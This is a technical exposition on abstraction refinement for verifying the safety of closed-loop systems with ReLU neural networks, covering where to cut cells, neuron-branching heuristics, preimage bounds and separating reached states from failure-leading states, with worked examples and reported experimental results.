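Cutting at a switching point can remove the error that makes a transition loose. For example, the function g(x) = x − ReLU(x) on [−1,2] equals x below zero and 0 above, so its true range is [−1,0]. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0,2] from [−1,2] and gets [−3,2].

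| Cell | True range | Interval arithmetic | With the affine formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1,0] | [−1,0] | [−1,0] | g(x) = x, giving [−1,0] |
| [0,2] | 0 | [−2,2] | g(x) = 0, giving 0 |
| [−1,0.5] | [−1,0] | [−1.5,0.5] | none, since the neuron switches inside |
| [0.5,2] | 0 | [−1.5,1.5] | g(x) = 0, giving 0 |

Cutting at 0 makes both halves exact only if the analysis also substitutes the affine formula. Otherwise it still subtracts [0,2] from [0,2] as if the two terms were unrelated. Bisecting at 0.5 leaves the left half loose, because the neuron can still be either on or off there.

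Sometimes the substitution is enough without a cut. When we wrote f as 4x − 15.5 + 3.5·ReLU(5 − x), interval arithmetic produced a loose edge from [2,4) to U. But 5 − x is positive throughout that cell, so the neuron is always on and f simplifies to 2 + 0.5x. The computed range is then [3,4), and the loose edge disappears. With this form of f, the proof needed 64 pieces of B when we used equal halving, but it needs only two if we cut B at 5 and substitute.

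Substitution also removes the loose edge across the cut at 4, because the computed image of [2,4) now ends exactly where the true image does. Bisection could never remove that edge.

In higher dimensions, an affine function maps a polyhedron to another polyhedron. The analysis doesn't need to enclose the result in a box, which would make the bound loose again. To decide whether a piece P has an edge to a cell Q, it can use a linear-programming solver to look for a state x in P whose image Cx + d lies in Q, where f(x) = Cx + d on P. If P and Q are both polyhedra, the solver either finds such a state or proves that there is none.

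Cutting where neurons switch on or off eventually removes loose transitions. Once all the neurons, at most N of them, are fixed on or off within each piece, every remaining edge has a witness. Repeated bisection, by contrast, only approaches this exactness as the cells shrink.

### What the cut does not repair

In the original running example, every edge is real, and the false path comes from merged states. Cutting B at 5 still finishes the proof in one split, because f maps [2,5) to [3,4.5). The cut works only by luck, since 5 lies in the window from 4 to 31/6 but neither A nor U was used to choose it.

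For example, if we add a second neuron so that the next state is f(x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 8), the system is still safe, since only states above 8 behave differently. If we cut at 8, where the new neuron switches, the path A→[2,8)→U remains because both its edges correspond to real transitions. Trajectories from A arrive in [2,3), and the state 7 in the same piece still moves to 12.5.

Cutting at every neuron doesn't guarantee success either. With the original f, if the initial set also includes [5,5.1), these added states move to [4.5,4.9) and stay safe. But the cell [5,10) now contains both initial states and states that step into U, so the checker reports the path [5,10)→U. No neuron switches inside this cell, and its edges are already exact. To remove the path, we have to cut somewhere between 5.1 and 6.375, and the activation pattern for one step gives no reason to cut there.

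Exact transitions therefore guarantee neither one-step nor eventual progress when the false path comes from merged states.

### Choosing the neuron

A cell in a realistic system may contain the boundaries of dozens of neurons, and cutting at all of them would be wasteful. Most research on choosing among them comes from neural network verification, where the task is to prove automatically that every input in a region gives an acceptable output.

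The order of the cuts can matter a great deal. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small example with inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the question is whether it can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier cuts at the first neuron, x₁ is at most zero in the half where that neuron is off. The second neuron is then off too, so the output is zero and this half needs no more cuts. If the verifier cuts at the second neuron instead, the half where that neuron is off leaves the first undecided and may need another cut.

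A simple rule is to cut the neuron with the loosest relaxation. If a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, verifiers usually enclose the ReLU in a triangle. Its upper side is the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the function's values at the two ends. The triangle is more precise than interval arithmetic and gives the exact range of g on [−1,2] without a cut. But with many neurons, the triangles' errors add up. The width of the input range is a rough measure of a neuron's error. Another score, polarity, favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero.

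Width does not measure how much a neuron affects the output. In the example with two neurons, x − 5 ranges over [−3,5) on B and x − 8 ranges over [−6,2), so both have width 8. But the first neuron has an output weight of 3.5 and the second only 0.1. A score that includes sensitivity would choose the cut at 5, as the smear does when it weights an input's width by its slope. BaBSR, a common score of this type, estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound.

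### Using the counterexample to choose

These scores describe a neuron's error over the whole region, but the proof may fail because of an error at one point. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses that point to choose which neuron to split.

1. Compute a linear lower bound w·x + b on the safety margin, which is positive when the output is acceptable. If the bound is positive throughout the region, the proof is complete.
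2. Otherwise, find the corner x* of the input box where the bound is lowest. This takes almost no computation: use the lower end of each input whose weight in w is positive or zero, and the upper end of the others.
3. Run the actual network on x*. If the output is unacceptable, the failure is real.
4. If the output is acceptable, x* is a spurious counterexample. Score the undecided neurons at x*, and split the one with the highest score.

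The score, called the Directional Relaxation Gap, is

|a| × (upper side of the triangle at z* − ReLU(z*)),

where z* is the neuron's input at x* and a is the weight of the neuron's output in the bound. It applies only when a is negative, because then the bound relies on the upper side of the triangle. When a is positive, the bound relies on the lower side, whose slope the verifier can adjust without splitting. Li and colleagues set the score of these neurons to zero.

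They illustrate the score with two neurons, one whose input ranges from −2 to 18 and another whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At x*, the point where the proof failed, their inputs are 8 and 0. The upper sides there are at 9 and 2, while the true outputs are 8 and 0, so the errors are 1 and 2. If both neurons have the same weight, splitting the second removes twice as much error at x* as splitting the first, which a width rule would choose.

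Li and colleagues used the verifier α-β-CROWN to test the score on image classifiers. The table gives the mean number of search branches, with the median in brackets. FSB is a slower method that tries candidate splits before choosing one.

| Network | BaBSR | Directional Relaxation Gap | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
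| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

A few hard problems account for the reduction from 1,699 branches to 8, since most of these problems needed almost no branching, judging by the medians. Mean time fell only from 9.80 seconds to 7.07. On the Wide network, the new score usually did at least as well as BaBSR, but it did much worse on a few problems, which raised its mean.

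Experiments with altered scores give stronger evidence that the details matter. When Li and colleagues replaced a with the gradient of the actual network, the mean number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. A neuron that is off at x* has no gradient, even if its triangle causes much of the error. Measuring the error at the centre of the region instead of at x* raised the mean on the Wide network from 52,884 to 79,847. Counting errors on both sides of the triangle took an average of 43,855 branches on the Base problems that both versions solved, compared with 578 for the original score.

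The same approach should work for a loose edge, using "f(x) stays out of the next cell" as the property. It doesn't guarantee progress in one step, because the split makes one neuron exact but errors in the others may still keep the bound too low at x*.

### Learning which neuron to split

Swisa and Katz train a policy to choose which neuron to split and whether to explore its on or off case first. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy according to the rewards its choices receive. The policy's inputs are each neuron's bounds and its scores under existing rules, the depth of the search, and the number of undecided neurons. The penalty for a choice is the number of splits needed to finish that part of the search, divided by 2^k − 1, the most that k undecided neurons could require. Training takes about two hours, starting with imitation of existing rules and continuing by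 trial and error.

The learned policy timed out on 23 of 170 safety queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, compared with 25 for BaBSR, 27 for polarity and 63 for pseudo-impact, a rule based on the effects of earlier splits. Its mean time was 693 seconds, about 10% less than that of polarity, the fastest of the other rules. In a second test, which checked whether small input changes could alter a network's advice, the policy was 5.88% faster than polarity and 56.20% faster than pseudo-impact.

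The gains over the best existing rules are modest, but the setting suits transition graphs. Swisa and Katz assume many related queries about one network, and building a graph requires queries about the same f for thousands of cells. The training time would then be spread over all those queries.

When the analysis follows a path for several steps, it must also choose which time step to split at. Lin and Hong (2026) study this choice in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. Recurrent networks feed their hidden state back into themselves at every step, so Lin and Hong treat each neuron at each step as a separate candidate. They rank the candidates with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. They keep the top five and split the earliest first, because an error at an early step affects every later step.

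Lin and Hong found that refinement helped less on longer sequences. They tested ReLU networks with 64 hidden neurons on image sequences that the initial bounds had failed to certify. Refinement certified 32 of 50 sequences with 8 steps, but only 12 of 50 with 32 steps. They attribute the drop to a fixed number of splits removing a smaller share of the error accumulated over a longer sequence.

They also tested tanh, a smooth activation function with no switching point. Splitting a tanh neuron tightens its bounds but never makes them exact. For networks with 64 hidden neurons, the number certified fell from 30 of 50 to 4 of 50 over the same range of lengths. In another test, on gated recurrent networks, they placed each cut where it most reduced the area between the upper and lower bounds. For ReLU, this rule puts the cut at zero, the usual switching point.

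### Storing the cut or using it for one check

A cut can be stored in the graph, where the pieces become new abstract states with their own edges, or used only while the analysis checks a transition. In a temporary cut, the analysis divides the cell, checks each piece and draws the edge if any piece requires it. It then discards the pieces, so the graph gains no cells. The neuron-splitting methods of Li, Swisa, Lin and their colleagues all use temporary cuts.

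In two dimensions, k straight boundaries can divide a cell into as many as 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces. Ten boundaries give up to 56 pieces, and in four dimensions up to 386. Storing them all would multiply the number of cells. *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2015) notes that subdividing every cell quickly enlarges the problem, and its method refines only the cells in a chosen set.

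But a temporary cut can only remove loose transitions. If we cut B at 5 just to check its edge to U, the edge and the false path remain, because states like 7 in the upper piece do reach U. Storing the same cut completes the proof, because the graph then shows that trajectories from A arrive in the lower piece, which has no edge to U. A reasonable policy is to cut temporarily first, and store a cut only when every edge on the false path has a witness.

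With temporary cuts, the analysis may repeat the same work in many checks. One remedy is to keep the results rather than the cells. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) follows each abstract counterexample with sets of concrete states and caches the results for later use.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes keeping facts learned during the splits. If a combination of neuron states turns out to be impossible throughout the input domain, the verifier stores that fact and skips the combination in later checks. Gokavarapu proves that this is sound but reports no experimental results.

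In the running example, suppose the neuron is off at one step and on at the next. Then x ≤ 5 and 2 + 0.5x ≥ 5. Adding half of the first inequality to the second gives 4.5 ≥ 5, a contradiction. The stored fact is that a neuron that is off stays off, so the states below 5 form an invariant. This arithmetic from a temporary check is the entire safety proof for the example. Interpolants, which a later section covers, turn contradictions like this into cuts.

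### Enumerating all the affine pieces

For a small enough network, we can compute every affine piece in advance. Vincent and Schwager do this by moving from each piece to its neighbours.

1. Run the network on any state and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern, and use linear programs to discard those that have no effect on the shape of the piece.
3. Each remaining inequality describes a face shared with a neighbouring piece. Flip the neurons that switch at that face to get the neighbour's pattern.
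4. Repeat until there are no new patterns.

Earlier exact methods worked through the network one layer at a time and gave no result until the end. This method can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe piece. On two collision-avoidance networks that violated a safety property, it found a violation in 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.70 and 1.49 seconds for the fastest alternative. On two networks that satisfied the property, it had to examine every piece and took about twice as long as the fastest exact method.

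The runway system's state has only two dimensions, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, but the loop has 93,298 affine pieces, about as many as the cells in a 305-by-305 grid. Computing them took 44 hours. Storing every piece as an abstract state would make all the affine formulas exact, but most of the cuts between pieces might have nothing to do with the false path.

Cheng and colleagues also face too many pieces, so they group activation patterns into a few regimes where the network is roughly affine. They do this to explain a network's predictions. For a safety proof, we would also need to bound the error that the grouping introduces.

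### Cutting the affine pieces further

Once f is affine on every cell, further cuts have to depend on where the states go. *Formal analysis of piecewise affine systems through formula-guided refinement* (Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues, 2013) covers systems with a known affine rule on each of several polyhedra. The method looks for the largest set of initial states from which a property is certain to hold, rather than following one counterexample at a time. It cuts only the cells for which the graph analysis has not yet determined whether the property holds. Each such cell is cut along the preimages of its successors, which separates the states that can step into a given successor from those that cannot.

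In the running example, suppose we start with the cells [0,2), [2,5), [5,10) and U. The first two are safe, so only [5,10) needs refinement. It has edges to [2,5), to itself and to U, and the preimages of these cells divide it at 5.125 and 6.375. The lowest piece steps into [2,5) and is safe, while the highest steps into U. The split also removes the false path that survived when we added [5,5.1) to the initial set, because those states now lie in the lowest piece.

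The middle piece, [5.125,6.375), is still undecided. The next round divides it at 5.15625 and 5.46875, leaving the middle piece undecided again. Each round adds two cells and makes the undecided interval a quarter as wide, but the interval always contains the fixed point 31/6. Every state just above 31/6 eventually reaches U, so the method never finishes, even though all the affine formulas and preimages are exact. For the original initial set, [0,2), the proof was complete before the first round.

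Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to terminate, so they limit the number of rounds. With a limit of 20, a two-dimensional model of a genetic switch grew from 9 cells to 423 in 29 seconds, and the method settled 99.8% of the state space. A three-dimensional model of an oscillating gene network grew from 27 cells to 2,845 in 17 minutes, with 99.62% settled.

The number of new cells depends on whether the next state is certain. If each state has exactly one successor, a cell with k successor cells breaks into at most k groups. The 2010 conference version covers this case and creates one new cell per successor cell. The later version allows uncertain constants in the affine rules, so one state can step into several cells. A cell can then break into up to 2^k groups, one for each combination of successor cells. A learned model with an error bound ε has the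 same problem, since the true next state may fall on either side of a cell boundary.

Vincent and Schwager also use preimages, but they grow one safe set instead of refining a graph. They start with a small invariant around a stable fixed point, then repeatedly add the states that step into it. In the running example, starting from [0,5) would give [0,5.125), then [0,5.15625), and so on, with the upper endpoint approaching 31/6. Each set is an invariant, so the process can stop once one contains all the initial states.

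For the runway system, 51 such steps produced two sets made of 13,805 polyhedra in total. The number of polyhedra doesn't depend only on the number of affine pieces. A learned pendulum model has only 217 pieces, but the set of states in which some choice of torque can keep the pendulum within its limits needed 958 polyhedra and took 10 hours to compute.

Vincent and Schwager found that several of their learned models were continuous and invertible, although training did not require this. The preimage of a connected set under such a model is also connected, so the search can spread outwards from a known part of the preimage and ignore everything else. For ten steps of the van der Pol model, the search explored 2,735 pieces instead of 33,946 and took one minute instead of 16.

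Checking a proposed invariant may require even fewer pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) checks invariants whose boundary is the zero level of a ReLU network. It examines only the affine pieces that meet this boundary and tests whether the motion there ever points outwards. This is enough because the systems it considers move continuously, so a trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. The method doesn't carry over directly to systems that move in steps, because a state deep inside the set may jump straight out of it.

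## Separating the reached states from the failure-leading states

The original CEGAR loop, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, computes the reached states and the failure-leading states of the failing cell, then splits the cell so that no piece contains both kinds. The split therefore depends on where trajectories start and which states are unsafe. A cut where a neuron switches depends on neither, because the network's weights alone determine where it switches.

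To write this exactly, let the false path be P₀→P₁→…→Pₘ. Let R₀ be the initial states in P₀, and let Rᵢ₊₁ be the part of f(Rᵢ) that lies in Pᵢ₊₁. The failing cell Pₖ is the last one for which Rₖ is not empty. Its failure-leading states are

F = {x in Pₖ : f(x) lies in Pₖ₊₁}.

Rₖ and F have no state in common, because a trajectory arriving at such a state would continue into Pₖ₊₁.

In the running example, the reached states of B are [2,3) and the failure-leading states are [6.375,10), so any cut from 3 to 6.375 removes the spurious path A→B→U. An obvious choice is the midpoint, 4.6875. This cut also completes the proof, because the lower piece [2,4.6875) is invariant under f, which maps it to [3,4.34375).

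But that was luck, because the middle of the gap depends on where trajectories enter B and where they could leave it for U, whereas an invariant depends on what f does in between. Suppose the unsafe set starts at 14 instead of 10, and B extends up to 14. The system is now further from failure, but the failure-leading states start at 7.375, so the middle of the gap moves up to 5.1875, just above the window for an invariant, which ends at 31/6. Since f(5.1875) = 5.25, the checker finds the new path A→[2,5.1875)→[5.1875,14)→U. In the second round, the rule separates [2,3) from [5.171875,5.1875), cuts at about 4.09 and finishes the proof.

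### How many separations a false path can survive

We assume that all edges are exact, meaning that each corresponds to a concrete step. We split Pₖ into two pieces, one containing all the reached states and the other all the failure-leading ones. The first piece has no edge to Pₖ₊₁ because none of its states steps there, so if the path survives, it must go through the second piece.

If every step from Pₖ₋₁ into Pₖ lands on a reached state, then the second piece has no edge from Pₖ₋₁, and the split removes the path. This proves one-step progress for the running example, because every state in A is initial and so every step from A into B lands on a reached state.

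This condition is needed, although Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues conclude that separation eliminates the counterexample without requiring it. Suppose we had divided the states between A and U at 3.4, giving the false path A→[2,3.4)→[3.4,10)→U. Trajectories from A reach [3.4,3.5) in the failing cell, [3.4,10), and the failure-leading states are still [6.375,10). A cut at 3.6 separates these two sets. But f maps [3.2,3.4) to [3.6,3.7), so the cell [2,3.4) has a real edge to the upper piece, [3.6,10), and the path A→[2,3.4)→[3.6,10)→U remains. No trajectory from A is in [3.2,3.4) at that step, but the graph doesn't record this.

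The surviving path fails earlier than the original, at [2,3.4), because no trajectory following it can enter [3.6,10). Cutting that cell at 3.1 removes the path. In general, each separation either removes the path or moves its failing cell at least one place closer to the start. If P₀ contains only initial states and the path never visits a cell twice, k separations are enough to remove it, provided the loop keeps working on this path. A shortest path to failure never repeats a cell, so the rule gives eventual progress with a known limit, and one-step progress when k is 1.

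Tian and Duan compute their dead states from all the states that the previous cell can send into the failing cell, whether or not a trajectory from the initial set reaches them. If these states are disjoint from the failure-leading ones, separating the two sets removes the path at once. However, a false path may contain no cell where the two sets are disjoint, so testing for such a cell can miss false paths.

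### How loose transitions break the argument

The proof uses exact edges on both sides of the cut, but interval arithmetic adds a loose edge on each side when f is written as 4x − 15.5 + 3.5·ReLU(5 − x). On the lower piece, [2,4.6875), it computes a range of about −6.4 to 13.75, which adds an edge from this piece to U. On A, it computes a range of −5 to 10, which adds an edge from A to the upper piece. The graph therefore still has a path to U through each piece, even though the cut separates the reached states from the failure-leading states perfectly.

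Applying the rule again to the lower piece doesn't help, because that piece contains no failure-leading states. But the analysis may not need a tighter bound. If it computed the failure-leading states with a method that never misses one, it has already proved that no state below 6.375 steps into U, so it can delete the loose edge from the lower piece to U. Similarly, the calculation that put the reached states in [2,3) covered all of A, so it rules out any edge from A to the upper piece.

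The circuit checker of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues also produces loose edges, which they call virtual transitions. It approximates some parts of the circuit separately to save memory, and its refinement step treats the resulting false transitions like any others. Refinement still terminates because a circuit has finitely many states.

### Why irrelevant states make the choice hard

A cut between two intervals is easy to place, but circuits have many variables. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe a cell by a set of allowed values for each variable or small cluster of related variables. To refine the cell, they divide these sets into groups, and every combination of groups becomes a new cell.

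They give an example with two variables, one with the values 3, 4 and 5 and the other with 7, 8 and 9.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | failure-leading | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 8 | reached | irrelevant | failure-leading |
| 9 | irrelevant | reached | reached |

One valid refinement keeps columns 3 and 4 together and separates everything else, which gives six cells. A better one groups columns 4 and 5, and also rows 7 and 9, which gives four cells. No refinement can have fewer, because row 8 contains both kinds of state, so we need at least two groups of columns, and column 3 also contains both kinds, so we need at least two groups of rows.

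Finding the refinement with the fewest cells, called the coarsest refinement, is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. The proof starts from the known hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into as few cliques (sets of vertices that are all joined to each other) as possible. It turns the graph into a table with one row and one column per vertex.

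- The entry where a vertex's row meets its own column is failure-leading.
- If two vertices are joined, the entries where they meet are irrelevant.
- If they are not joined, those entries are reached.

Two columns can share a group unless some row has a reached state in one and a failure-leading state in the other. If vertices i and j are not joined, row i has a failure-leading state in column i and a reached state in column j, so the columns must be separated. If the vertices are joined, no row has such a conflict. A group of columns is therefore allowed exactly when its vertices form a clique, so finding the fewest groups of columns means finding the fewest cliques. To stop rows from merging, the proof adds columns that give each row a different binary number, and one more row that keeps the new columns apart.

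In a graph where vertex a is joined to b and b is joined to c, but a is not joined to c, column b can share a group with either a or c, but a and c cannot be together. The irrelevant entries allow both choices for b, and in a large table every such choice affects what can be merged later. Even getting close to the smallest number of groups appears to be hard. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues argue that good approximations would also solve graph colouring approximately, which other researchers have shown to be hard, but they leave out the full proof.

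The theorem depends on which shapes the cells can take. A refinement of a circuit can group 7 with 9 and leave out 8, but an interval cannot. If the state is one number and all cells are intervals, we always get the fewest pieces by sweeping from left to right and cutting only when the current piece would otherwise contain both reached and failure-leading states.

### The easy case and the heuristic

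If the cell has no irrelevant states, there is only one coarsest refinement, and the PolyRefine algorithm of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues computes it in polynomial time. PolyRefine keeps two values of a variable together only if replacing one with the other doesn't change whether a state is reached, for any values of the other variables.

This condition is necessary because if replacing a with b turned a reached state into an unreached one, the new state would have to be failure-leading, and keeping a and b together would put both states in one cell. It is also sufficient because, given two states in the same new cell, we can turn the first into the second by changing one variable at a time. No change affects whether the state is reached, so the two states are either both reached or both failure-leading.

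When there are irrelevant states, the heuristic treats them all as failure-leading and runs the same algorithm. In the three-by-three example, this gives six cells, while treating them all as reached would give nine. The minimum is four, which requires assigning some irrelevant states to each side. In the running example, the heuristic would cut at 3, the lower edge of the gap.

On a PCI bus design, the checker with this heuristic was about four times as fast as one that only dropped variables with no effect on the property. It was about 40 times as fast on the largest industrial design in the same test. Much of this speedup may come from the initial abstraction, so the test is weak evidence for the splitting rule.

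Tian and Duan avoid the NP-hard problem by adding a variable that records whether a state is dead, bad or neither. This splits the failing cell into at most three pieces and leaves all other cells unchanged, but the pieces can have any shape. In a finite model the analysis can store such sets directly, but in a continuous one it would have to compute with the exact boundaries of the dead and bad sets.

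### Choosing a small set of variables

Another way to abstract a circuit is to hide some of its variables. States that agree on the visible variables then share a cell, and refinement makes some hidden variables visible. In *SAT based Abstraction-Refinement using ILP and Machine Learning Techniques* (2002), Clarke, Gupta and colleagues looked for the fewest hidden variables that distinguish every reached state from every failure-leading state.

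An integer program can find the smallest set of variables to make visible that separates the reached states from the failure-leading states. Let vᵢ be 1 if variable i becomes visible and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes the sum of the vᵢ. For each pair of a reached state and a failure-leading state, one constraint requires at least one variable on which the two differ to be visible.

For example, let the reached states be 0101 and 1110, and the failure-leading states 1111 and 0001. The states 0101 and 0001 differ only in the second variable, so v₂ must be 1. The states 1110 and 1111 differ only in the fourth, so v₄ must be 1. The states 0101 and 1111 differ in the first and third, so v₁ + v₃ must be at least 1. The remaining pair differs in all four variables, so the other constraints already separate it. The smallest solution selects three variables, either the first, second and fourth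 or the second, third and fourth.

Integer programs can take a long time to solve, so Clarke, Gupta and colleagues also use decision trees. A decision tree classifies a state by testing one variable at a time until it can label the state as reached or failure-leading. A greedy algorithm builds the tree by choosing the variable that best separates the remaining examples at each step. Every variable tested in the tree becomes visible. These variables separate the examples because two states with different labels must differ on at least one of them. The set may not be the smallest possible, although in the example a tree also gives a set of three.

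For a realistic circuit, both sets of states are too large to list. Their best sampling method builds up the examples as follows.

1. Start with no chosen variables.
2. Ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula, for a reached state and a failure-leading state that agree on all the chosen variables.
3. If there is such a pair, add it to the examples, compute a new separating set and repeat.
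4. If there is none, stop. The chosen variables separate the two full sets, even though the method has seen only a few states from each.

The table shows some of the running times, in seconds, from two sets of runs on versions of an interface control circuit. SMV is an ordinary model checker that doesn't use this refinement. A dash means there was no result.

| Circuit | SMV | Integer program | Decision tree | Decision tree, step-by-step sampling |
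|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU50, first set | 23.3 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| IU55, first set | – | – | 2,072 | 3.0 |
| IU85, first set | 2,832 | 33.1 | 44.6 | 25.2 |
| IU50, second set | 1,754 | 160.4 | 85.1 | 15,120 |
| IU75, second set | – | 1,080 | 586.7 | 130.5 |

Refinement was usually much faster than SMV on the larger circuits, but choosing the fewest variables at each step did not reliably give the fastest proof. Step-by-step sampling had the best times on most circuits but by far the worst on IU50 in the second set. A small separating set rules out the current false path efficiently, but it may be a poor choice for the next one. Clarke, Gupta and colleagues suggest looking for criteria other than size. Tian and Duan add that choosing the fewest variables may not produce the fewest cells.

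*A Probabilistic Learning Approach for Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, a later paper by He, Song and colleagues, speeds up the separation step by combining sampling with an evolutionary algorithm. It reports speeds 100 to 10,000 times those of the decision-tree solver with sampling.

The same integer program works for continuous states if we replace the variables with a list of candidate predicates, such as "x is below 5" or "this neuron is on". It then picks the fewest predicates that separate all the sampled pairs. The candidates limit how good the result can be, and if there is a pair that no candidate separates, the program has no solution.

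### Separating polyhedra with a hyperplane

For continuous states, we can also compute a new predicate directly from the two sets. Alur, Dang and Ivančić do this for hybrid systems with linear dynamics in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*. Their abstract states record which of a list of linear predicates hold, so the method's success depends on the list. To extend the list after a spurious counterexample, they look for hyperplanes that separate polyhedra. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues contrast this method with their own local refinement.

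Two disjoint convex sets always have a hyperplane between them. If both are closed, bounded polyhedra, we can find one by computing the closest pair of points, p in the reached set and q in the failure-leading set. The hyperplane halfway between them is

(q − p)·x = (q − p)·(p + q)/2.

The hyperplane separates the sets because no reached state lies further in the direction of q than p does. If one did, the reached set, being convex, would contain the whole line segment from p to that state, and a short move from p along the segment would give a reached state closer to q. This is impossible because p is already the closest. The same argument applies to q. In the running example, p is 3 and q is 6.375 once we include the endpoints, so the formula puts the cut at 4.6875. A support vector machine fits the same kind of hyperplane between sampled states.

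The hyperplane is usually slanted, so an analysis restricted to boxes cannot use it. A single axis-aligned cut can separate the two sets exactly when the smallest boxes around them are disjoint, because then the sets' ranges don't overlap in at least one coordinate. Otherwise the analysis needs several cuts.

With exact sets, separation can also handle the cases where bisection failed and there is no gap between the two sets. It cuts where the sets meet, whether that is a third of the way across a cell or along a slanted line.

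### When the failure-leading states are not convex

A neural network's failure-leading states need not form a single polyhedron. On a piece where the network is affine, f(x) = Cx + d. If the next cell contains the states y with Hy ≤ h, the failure-leading states on this piece satisfy

HCx ≤ h − Hd.

This, together with the inequalities for the piece and the failing cell, defines a polyhedron. F is the union of these polyhedra over all the affine pieces that meet the cell.

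For example, the network g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If the cell is [−3,3], the reached states are [−1,1], and the next cell is everything from 2 upwards, then the failure-leading states are [−3,−2] and [2,3]. These lie on both sides of the reached states, so no single cut can separate them from the reached states.

One hyperplane is enough when the whole failure-leading set lies on one side of it and the whole reached set lies on the other. For closed, bounded sets, such a hyperplane exists exactly when their convex hulls, the smallest convex sets that contain them, are disjoint. In the running example, this always holds for interval cells because f is increasing, so the states that step into an interval also form an interval.

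If the hulls overlap but the reached set is convex, we can separate the failure-leading polyhedra from it one by one. The first hyperplane cuts off a piece containing the first polyhedron and no reached states. We then cut only the remaining piece, so q polyhedra need at most q cuts and give at most q + 1 cells. One cut often removes several polyhedra, so it makes sense to try one hyperplane for each group of neighbouring polyhedra.

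A reached set made of several polyhedra is harder to separate, because a hyperplane that separates one of them from a failure-leading polyhedron may cut through another. With r reached polyhedra and q failure-leading ones, separation requires rq hyperplanes in the worst case, one for each pair.

### Computing the two sets through a network

Computing the reached states takes k forward steps through f, one for each edge from the initial cell to the failing cell, but computing the failure-leading states takes only one backward step, however long the path is.

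In the forward steps, each affine piece maps a polyhedron to another polyhedron, but the number of polyhedra can grow at every step, as the number of affine pieces did in the van der Pol model. Most analyses therefore enclose the result in a simpler set after each step, and the error from each enclosure carries over to the next step. A bounded polyhedron is easy to map forwards if we store its corners, because we just map each corner. If we store inequalities instead, we may have to eliminate variables, which can produce exponentially many new inequalities.

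Going backwards through one affine piece is easy with inequalities, because the formula HCx ≤ h − Hd works even if C has no inverse. Preimages take a lot of computation because there are many affine pieces. Vincent and Schwager's enumeration method computes preimages exactly, but it may have to visit every piece that meets the failing cell.

To avoid the enumeration, we can bound the failure-leading states from outside. Suppose the next cell requires some coordinate of f(x) to be at least t, and a verifier has found a linear upper bound u·x + v on that coordinate, valid throughout the cell. Then every failure-leading state satisfies

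u·x + v ≥ t,

which is already a half-space. If the next cell has several inequalities, each gives its own half-space, and F lies in their intersection. A verifier can compute each linear bound by working backwards through the layers, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

We can then repeat the calculation on the smaller region that remains, where the bounds are tighter. In the running example, the neuron's input x − 5 ranges from −3 to 5 on B. The upper side of the triangle around the ReLU is 5(x − 2)/8, which gives f(x) ≤ 2.6875x − 2.375. A state can reach 10 only if this upper bound is at least 10, so x must be at least 4.605. The table shows the next steps.

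| Pass | Region examined | Bound on the failure-leading states | Middle of the gap above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2,10) | [4.605,10) | 3.80 |
| 2 | [4.605,10) | [6.127,10) | 4.56 |
| 3 | [6.127,10) | [6.375,10) | 4.69 |

The third bound is exact because the neuron is always on above 5. All three cuts remove A→B→U, but only the last two give an invariant. After the first pass, the cut is at 3.80, the middle of the gap, and f maps the states just below it to about 3.90, which is above the cut. So the quality of the preimage bound can determine whether the proof needs more rounds, even when every available cut removes the current path.

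A linear lower bound on f gives an inner estimate of the failure-leading states instead. Since ReLU(x − 5) is never less than x − 5, f(x) is at least 4x − 15.5, so every state in B from 6.375 upwards steps into U. This estimate may leave out some failure-leading states, so it cannot show that a cut is correct, but any state in it is a witness for the edge from B to U.

If the outer bound overlaps the reached states, the analysis cannot yet choose a cut. In the absolute-value network, the triangle bounds over the whole cell add up to g(x) ≤ 3, so the outer bound on the failure-leading states is the entire cell. A temporary cut at 0, where both neurons switch, tightens the bound. On [0,3] the network computes x and the bound becomes [2,3], and on [−3,0] it becomes [−3,−2]. The analysis can then discard the cut at 0 and store cuts between the reached states and each of these intervals.

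If f also contains nonlinear physics, fixing every neuron doesn't make the preimage exact. The analysis then also needs linear bounds on the physics, and tightening those bounds may require temporarily dividing the cell along its state variables.

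## Separating two individual states

When f contains a large network, computing all the reached and failure-leading states of a cell can take too long. A faster rule needs only one state of each kind. It cuts the cell between a state that some trajectory reaches and a state that behaves differently. A simulation supplies the reached state, and the other can be the witness that the analysis found when it drew the edge out of the cell.

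In the running example, the trajectory that starts at 1 arrives in B at 2.5. The state 7 is a witness for the edge from B to U. Any cut between 2.5 and 7 separates these two states, but only a cut between 3 and 6.375 removes the path A→B→U.

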